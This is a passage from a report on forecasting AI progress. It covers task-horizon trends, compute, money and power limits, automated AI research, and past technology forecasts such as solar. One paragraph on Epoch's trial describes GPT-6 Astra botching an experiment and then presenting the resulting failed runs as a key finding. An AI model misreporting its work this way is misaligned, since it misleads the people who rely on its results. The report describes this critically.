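The 16 minutes for October is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. That is a doubling time of about five months, only somewhat slower than the three to four months on METR's chart since 2024. Most of the apparent stagnation is at the 80% level, because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks. This flattened the curve, and on a flat curve a model succeeds 80% of the time only on very short tasks.

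This calculation estimates two numbers from two data points, which leaves no data to check whether the formula suits OpenAI's results. The 80% figures depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices, rather than better models, could explain part of the improvement.

Even so, AI could be much less reliable at real work than tests suggest without improving much more slowly at it. OpenAI's figures support the claim of lower reliability more strongly than the claim of slower improvement. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33 and the doubling time were five months, AI would reach today's test level on real work in about two years.

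#### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may be the wrong index, because it covers mathematics as well as software and models can be better at one than the other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the full index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. A horizon for software work should probably use the software score, which would make the gap smaller for this model. The two-point difference between Astra's full and software scores is as large as its overall lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

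Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam had data for. On Lee's figures, Fable 5.1 led Astra by three points on software but trailed it overall. Better evidence may exist but is not public. METR looked at internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A large lead for Anthropic would not change the gaps at OpenAI and Google, because those compare each company's models with its own work. METR's estimate is for clearly defined tasks, so it does not show whether Anthropic has a similar gap.

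The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, is strongest at the 80% level. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of the tasks in the table were impossible, the implied 80% horizon in October for the remaining tasks would double to about 33 minutes, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 16. The share of impossible tasks could be higher among long tasks, but it must be below 20% among the shortest, because agents succeed at 80% of those. Impossible tasks therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. An employer might not want to make this correction, since real work includes badly specified requests.

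Success rates also vary a lot between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Inference code isn't obviously hard to check, so verifiability can't fully explain the variation.

Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. One that fails half the time can save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months.

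### Judgment tasks and office work

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In a similar test reported in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs with a strong preference for one proposal. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing,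 or not much worse than another researcher.

In tests like this, a good judgment is one that experienced people share, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

Epoch AI took a more direct approach by giving models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. The tasks fell into five categories and included designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch graded the results against a checklist of what it expects from its staff. The best two of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

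Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart with far too much in it. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depended on judgment.

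Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Scores of this kind can rise for a long time before the models save anyone much work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but a similar effect could mean that steady improvement in quality produces almost no finished work for years and then a lot of it quickly.

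The trial's score can also leave out this kind of success. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping tasks that models have mastered, scores will stay low even as models take over more work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better measure of automation than the score.

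### More code than software

Work can also speed up a lot without a matching rise in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

A bottleneck elsewhere in the process would produce such a gap. Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and approve it. If coding takes up a share c of the total time and becomes s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, then

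releases = 1 / (1 − c + c/s)

measured as a multiple of the old rate. A rise of 180% means that s is 2.8. Releases then go up by 30% if coding took about 36% of the time to begin with. The table keeps that share and increases only the coding speed.

| Coding speed | Releases |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.22 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.30 times |
| 4 times | 1.37 times |
| 16 times | 1.51 times |
| Unlimited | 1.56 times |

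Even if coding speed grew exponentially here, releases would still level off. The other steps alone determine the ceiling, so no measurement of coding would show it.

The 36% is derived from the simple model, and nobody measured it. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical gain in coding was smaller and the bottleneck may be less severe. Some of the extra activity may have produced code of little value, which would make the true speed-up smaller still.

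OpenAI expects a similar shift in AI research. In its September report, it wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Checking results is likely to be one of these tasks. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

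Bottlenecks can also lead a forecaster to predict too little progress. If AI later halved the time for everything except coding, the ceiling in the table would double from 1.56 to 3.12. Releases could then jump even if the coding trend didn't change.

### Why current uses may be a poor guide

Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that people who extrapolate from what AI already does will greatly underestimate its later effects. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at least minimally well. But he expects most of the economic value to come from tasks that AI cannot yet do, which have no trend to extrapolate.

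Erdil's main evidence is past forecasts. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to be useful mainly where a programmer could write rules for every contingency, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, which fitted the systems of the 2010s but not the ones that write text and code. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images, which were all prominent uses nine years later.

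Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on these would fall by about 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%, so output would rise by

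0.046 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

The result is proportional to the share of tasks that AI can handle, which Acemoglu took from studies of existing systems. If later systems could handle half of all tasks with the same savings, the result would be almost 9%. Erdil thinks the original figure is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", meaning improved versions of the language models of the time, but badly wrong as a forecast of AI in ten years.

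Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain. Developers already train models with about 10²⁴ operations, as many as a person's brain performs by the age of 30, so he concludes that the models mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find that algorithm. AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ in total by 2025, and Erdil expected a thousandfold increase by 2030. If the total needed is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, that increase would cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by 2030. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true chance should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

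These numbers have much weaker support than a trend line. Nothing in particular supports the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and the upper limit, which comes from thermodynamics, is probably far too high. The historical argument is stronger, but it shows only that AI gained abilities that forecasters had left out, and it helps little in predicting which abilities will come next or when.

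The evidence from 2026 fits both sides of this dispute. Agents finish a growing share of OpenAI's multi-hour tasks, and forecasters can extrapolate from that trend, although it is well below the trend from tests. In METR's evaluation-design task, no model produced anything useful. A score of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and it would be the same whether the first useful design was three months or ten years away.

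## What could sustain or stop AI progress

The doubling times in the last two sections describe growth in what AI models can do. That growth depends on compute (the computing power used to train and run models), money, electricity, training data and better algorithms. Researchers can estimate limits for several of these inputs, but not for AI capability itself.

### The inputs and their nearest limits

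Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

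The leading AI companies have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute about fourfold that year, while the latest estimate of growth in the world's total is 2.6-fold. If all three companies grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise by about half each year and reach 100% in 2028 or 2029. By then, at the latest, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

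Electricity limits single sites more than the industry as a whole. In 2024 Epoch AI studied how large a training run could be by 2030 and found that power and chip production were the tightest constraints, according to the news site The Decoder. A single site could probably get 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a training run spread over several sites could get 2 to 45. Even so, Epoch AI concluded that a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12, it will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in the two years before.

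Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI says a site of more than a gigawatt typically takes one to three years, and it gives four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion. A company that wants to quadruple its compute every year has to order four times its present capacity if building takes one year, and 64 times if it takes three. Investors would have to pay for most of that capacity before seeing what the intermediate models could do.

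Money may become the tightest limit. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the figure for 2027 at over $1 trillion. Their spending has been growing about 70% a year. According to Clawdbytes (2026), which summarizes an Epoch AI analysis, fourfold growth in compute would require spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year would raise spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current annual world output.

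How much data limits AI progress depends on the subject. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that developers make the best use of a given amount of compute by increasing a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so if compute grows fourfold each year, the amount of text must double each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text, some 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice material, because a computer can check which answers are right. Work that depends on judgment has no such substitute, so a data shortage would probably do the most harm there, where models are already weakest.

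Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the gain at about 3.5-fold a year, so a model that took 3,500 chips to train one year would take 1,000 the next. By that estimate, algorithms have contributed nearly as much as compute. Nobody has a good estimate of how far these gains can go. A shortage of compute could also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models.

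Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concludes that growth in all these inputs could continue to 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and says that automating research could speed up progress.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizons. They start from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. From the steady growth of both horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025, they derive that the horizon follows a power law, so that a 1% rise in effective compute always raises it by the same percentage, γ. This gives

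growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

The derivation rests on two assumptions: that progress in algorithms is limited by the compute available for experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute:

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

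Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Slower growth in compute slows AI progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. If compute growth halves, the length of tasks AI can complete takes twice as long to double.

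A slowdown in compute growth delays distant milestones most. If horizons double every seven months and compute growth halves two years from now, a milestone three doublings away still arrives on time, after 21 months. One that is eight doublings away takes 88 months instead of 56, because the last four and a half or so doublings take 14 months each. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. For a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

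Researchers tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in how much compute went into them. The law fitted fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers do not consider this result decisive.

The larger problem is that horizons have since grown faster than the model predicted. Up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and METR's horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. But on METR's revised tasks, horizons have grown 17-fold a year since 2024, about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as fourfold annual growth in compute. Something other than compute must have contributed, most likely reasoning training. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late, although slower compute growth could still cause long delays relative to the new trend.

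Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out AI systems that do research themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long restraints on AI development could last, includes them. In this model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, but the pace also rises as the AI improves. The modelled period starts when AI can take over coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every scientific field, by which time the pace is ten times as fast as at the start. If compute doubles every six months, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway between those two levels and about three months to cover the rest.

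If research compute stopped growing at the start, the whole distance would take about 31 months under the same equations, instead of 18. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon's growth rate would fall towards zero. The effect of a compute shortage therefore depends heavily on how much AI can speed up its own development.

### Revenue and borrowing

Chip makers funded each generation of chips with sales of the previous one, and AI companies are trying to do the same. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys the compute for still better ones. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

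So far, supply has limited AI sales more than demand has, which was never true of Concorde or VR headsets. An analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce is growing only three- to fourfold.

Anthropic's accounts illustrate how much the loop depends on continued growth. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year.

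At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold a year, so it could keep up with compute spending that quadruples annually. Growth of 25% a quarter would be exceptional in almost any other industry, but it is only 2.4-fold a year. If revenue growth fell to that rate and compute spending still quadrupled, compute would go from 59% of revenue to 96% within a year.

Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. That is far smaller than the losses at Meta's Reality Labs. The bigger risk is the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to about $90 billion a year. Anthropic can afford that if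 its revenue grows by a third and stays there, as long as its other costs are small. In practice, revenue needs to grow by considerably more than a third, but growth can be much slower than it is now.

The cloud companies have also begun to spend more than they earn. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can cover the difference with savings or debt. Reuters reported in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England saw this borrowing as a growing risk to the financial system. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular partly because chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers that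 then buy their products, so trouble at one company can quickly spread to the others.

A financial crisis would leave existing models as capable as before, and people would go on using them. It would mainly affect planned data centres, so the effect on capability might take a year or two to appear.

### When AI does the research

AI models can do part of the research that produces the next model. Computers also helped engineers design better chips, but people still did most of that research, and aircraft played no part in designing later aircraft. If AI models come to do all of the AI research, progress could speed up even with a fixed number of chips.

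Whether AI progress would keep speeding up depends on the returns to research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains that better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work the same chips can do. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

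Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. Every time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. This factor is 0.79 if r is 1.5, and 1.26 if r is 0.75.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time taken, r = 1.5 | Time taken, r = 0.75 |
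|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 12 months |
| 7th | 1.5 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 0.75 months | 48 months |
| All ten | 26 months | 210 months |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient. Those doublings take just over two years in one case and more than 17 years in the other. Someone who had seen only the first doubling could not tell which case they were in.

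With r at 1.5, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 29 months. Some limit it leaves out would slow progress before then. Eth and Davidson discuss two possible limits: a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. They think developers could partly get around both, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added training time to their forecasting model and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

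Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. But compute for experiments was also growing rapidly. If some of the improvement came from the extra experiments, r for research effort alone is lower and could be below 1.

By the same crude measure, r was about 5 for transistor density, which grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%. Despite this high r, progress in chips did not accelerate, because denser chips did not replace the researchers.

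Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical and estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On this view, AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor.

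### Has the speed-up begun?

The best public evidence comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing. They estimated that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

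The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

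If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. At the growth rates given earlier, compute contributes a factor of 4 a year and algorithms a factor of 3.5, for a combined factor of 14. Doubling that pace would mean a factor of 14 × 14, or 196, a year. Compute would still contribute only a factor of 4, so algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 49, which means improving about three times as fast as before.

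Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with compute fixed takes nine times the labour, because the rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because researchers are now using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

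These large numbers assume that Anthropic did not also give its researchers much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling progress through labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour, but if research compute also triples, three times the labour is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not the 80% that METR attributes to it. Tadepalli bases this argument on Anthropic's incentives rather than on figures for its research compute, so METR's figure could be too high, but this has not been shown. If Tadepalli is right, the faster pace will be harder to sustain, because research compute has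 to come from the same limited supply of chips and money.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu named AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

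The two statements may not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Naam argues, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady. Its index would then show no acceleration, though progress would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes since the October report.

METR's estimate does not refute Naam either. A lab that suddenly gains several times as much research labour will speed up whether r is above or below 1. The gain then fades as the easier ideas run out if r is below 1, but compounds if r is above 1 and AI does nearly all the work. One year of faster progress is consistent with both outcomes, so the pace in 2027 will be more informative, especially if METR can also see how much compute went into experiments.

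Forecasters can also extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, with the usual risks. Lifland and colleagues take the speed-up factor, subtract 1 so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles every five months. Starting from 2 in August 2026, the factor would reach 20 in May 2028. They expect roughly that speed-up from AI that can replace human coders. Their starting point is uncertain. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4, whereas an earlier METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2 and warned that its method probably gave too low a figure. Lifland and colleagues have since moved their dates forward, partly because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

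### The causes compared

AI now has most of what kept chips improving. But chip makers could fund their growth largely from sales, while AI companies are committing money well before they have the sales to cover it.

| Cause | Chips | Supersonic travel | Consumer VR | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better versions also got cheaper | Yes, for decades | No, Concorde used about four times the fuel per seat | Mostly | Yes for a given ability, but total spending keeps rising |
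| Demand kept up with supply | Usually exceeded it | No, few airlines bought | No, active use fell | Exceeds it |
| Sales paid for the next generation | Yes | No | No, Meta covered the losses | Partly, alongside heavy borrowing |
| Nearest technical limit | Far off for density, closer for clock speed | Drag near the speed of sound | Motion sickness and weight | None known for capability; chips and power limit compute |
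| Government restrictions | Minor | Ban on overland flights from 1973 | Minor | A possible cause of a slowdown |
| Research effort kept growing | Yes, 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 | No, there was no successor to Concorde | Yes at Meta, until recent cuts | Yes, rapidly |
| The product sped up research on its successor | Somewhat, through design software | No | No | Probably at Anthropic, by a disputed amount |

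## How accurate past technology forecasts have been, including those about AI

People remember transistors and Concorde because their outcomes were extreme. Few people write about a technology whose improvement slowed from 8% a year to 5%, so famous cases can't show how often trends continue.

*The future is not what it used to be* (1998) suggests that electronics may have given people an exaggerated idea of how fast the world is changing. According to the essay, someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

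To find out how often forecasts succeed, researchers have to score a whole list of them, including the dull ones.

### Studies that scored many forecasts

The most famous list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel of technologists rated those forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts by method and time span in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Wise examined predictions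 by Americans from an earlier period in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976).

A newer study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers a 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events).

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result | Direction of error |
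|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Less than half | Predictions of change and of no change did about equally well |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better on a 5-point scale, from eight judges | About 45% | Too much expected |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that named a year | Event came within 30% of the forecast span either side of that year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond | Too early as often as too late |
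| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 | Mostly too much expected |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 38 questions from 2022 | No pass mark; closer forecasts scored better | No single hit rate | Too little for AI, too much for climate technology |

The results of 14% and 0.76 for long-range forecasts can both be right because they come from very different scoring rules. If a 1996 forecast said a weapon would exist in 2020, a span of 24 years, Fye and colleagues would count it as a success only if the weapon appeared between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti would also accept a weapon that appeared in 2005, or a working prototype in any country. Forecasters seem much better at predicting whether something will exist by a distant date than when it will arrive.

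Vague wording makes scoring harder still. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain assertions, which removed the forecasters' doubts. Their judges had to guess what some forecasts meant, and graded them in 2018, two years before the target date. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Albright's judges disagreed most about ambiguous entries such as new techniques for keeping fit. They agreed much more about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, which are easy to check.

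Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected about that share to come true, which would make them badly overconfident. But they also wrote that their book did not attempt to predict the future. In addition, nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out how hard the questions were.

Nearly every entry in lists of this kind named something the forecaster expected to happen, so a judge could mark it wrong if it didn't. But neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti counted the important technologies that forecasters never mentioned. Their studies therefore can't show whether forecasters expect too much or too little overall.

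Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields in three of the studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those about technologies with mainly physical effects. Albright attributes computing's better record to sustained trends in capability and cost that already existed in 1967 and that forecasters could extend. This is encouraging for AI forecasting, although the successful forecasts mostly predicted which technologies would exist, which is easier than predicting how capable they would be.

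### Trend lines against expert judgment

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were best at predicting when an event would occur, but that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually. This may be because experts can also judge technologies that lack the series of measurements needed to draw a trend line.

When historical data are available, extrapolating from them has usually been at least as accurate as expert judgment. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods for energy costs in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (see the section on trend lines). The models' forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual costs in 2019. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did.

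In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

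Extrapolation also leaves room for judgment, as Cotra's choice between METR's older and newer trends showed.

### Solar power and the plateau that kept moving

Energy analysts spent about two decades predicting that growth in solar power was about to slow. The most influential were at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* each year. According to *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017), the agency expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by an average of 38%. Because growth compounds, ten years at 38% multiplies capacity by 25, compared with 5.7 at 19%.

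The table compares some later projections with installation figures from IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). IEA PVPS is a solar research programme within the agency but legally independent of it. Capacity is in gigawatts (GW).

| Projection | Quantity | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010 | Total capacity in 2024 | 180 GW | 2,276 GW |
| IEA, 2010 | Total capacity in 2030 | 294 GW | 2,973 GW by the end of 2025 |
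| IEA, 2018 | New capacity each year | Steady decline to 2035 | Rose from 109 GW in 2018 to 698 GW in 2025 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | New capacity in 2021 | 124–157 GW | 173 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | Highest yearly total up to 2024 | 120–125 GW | 602 GW, in 2024 |

The world reached the forecast 180 GW of solar capacity in January 2015, nine years early, according to RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. It had passed the forecast 294 GW by 2016, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The decline in the 2018 row comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* cites numbers from the commercial research firms BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie to show that the IEA was not alone in underestimating solar.

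The agency updated its figures every year by moving the starting point up to match the latest installations and drawing another nearly flat line from there, as Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains.

#### Were they forecasts?

The IEA replies that its scenarios were never forecasts. The stated aim of its 2019 World Energy Outlook was to explore possible futures and the consequences of different choices, according to Carbon Brief's *'Profound shifts' underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*. In the 2025 edition, the IEA calls one scenario "not a forecast or a prediction", according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*. The main 2018 scenario assumed that governments would renew current policies as they expired, but not go much further.

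This describes a scenario fairly, and governments did adopt stronger policies than the agency had assumed. But the policy assumption can't explain the whole error. Koomey notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by 20% to 25% with every doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of steady installations would have made them much cheaper. Cheaper panels would presumably have attracted more buyers.

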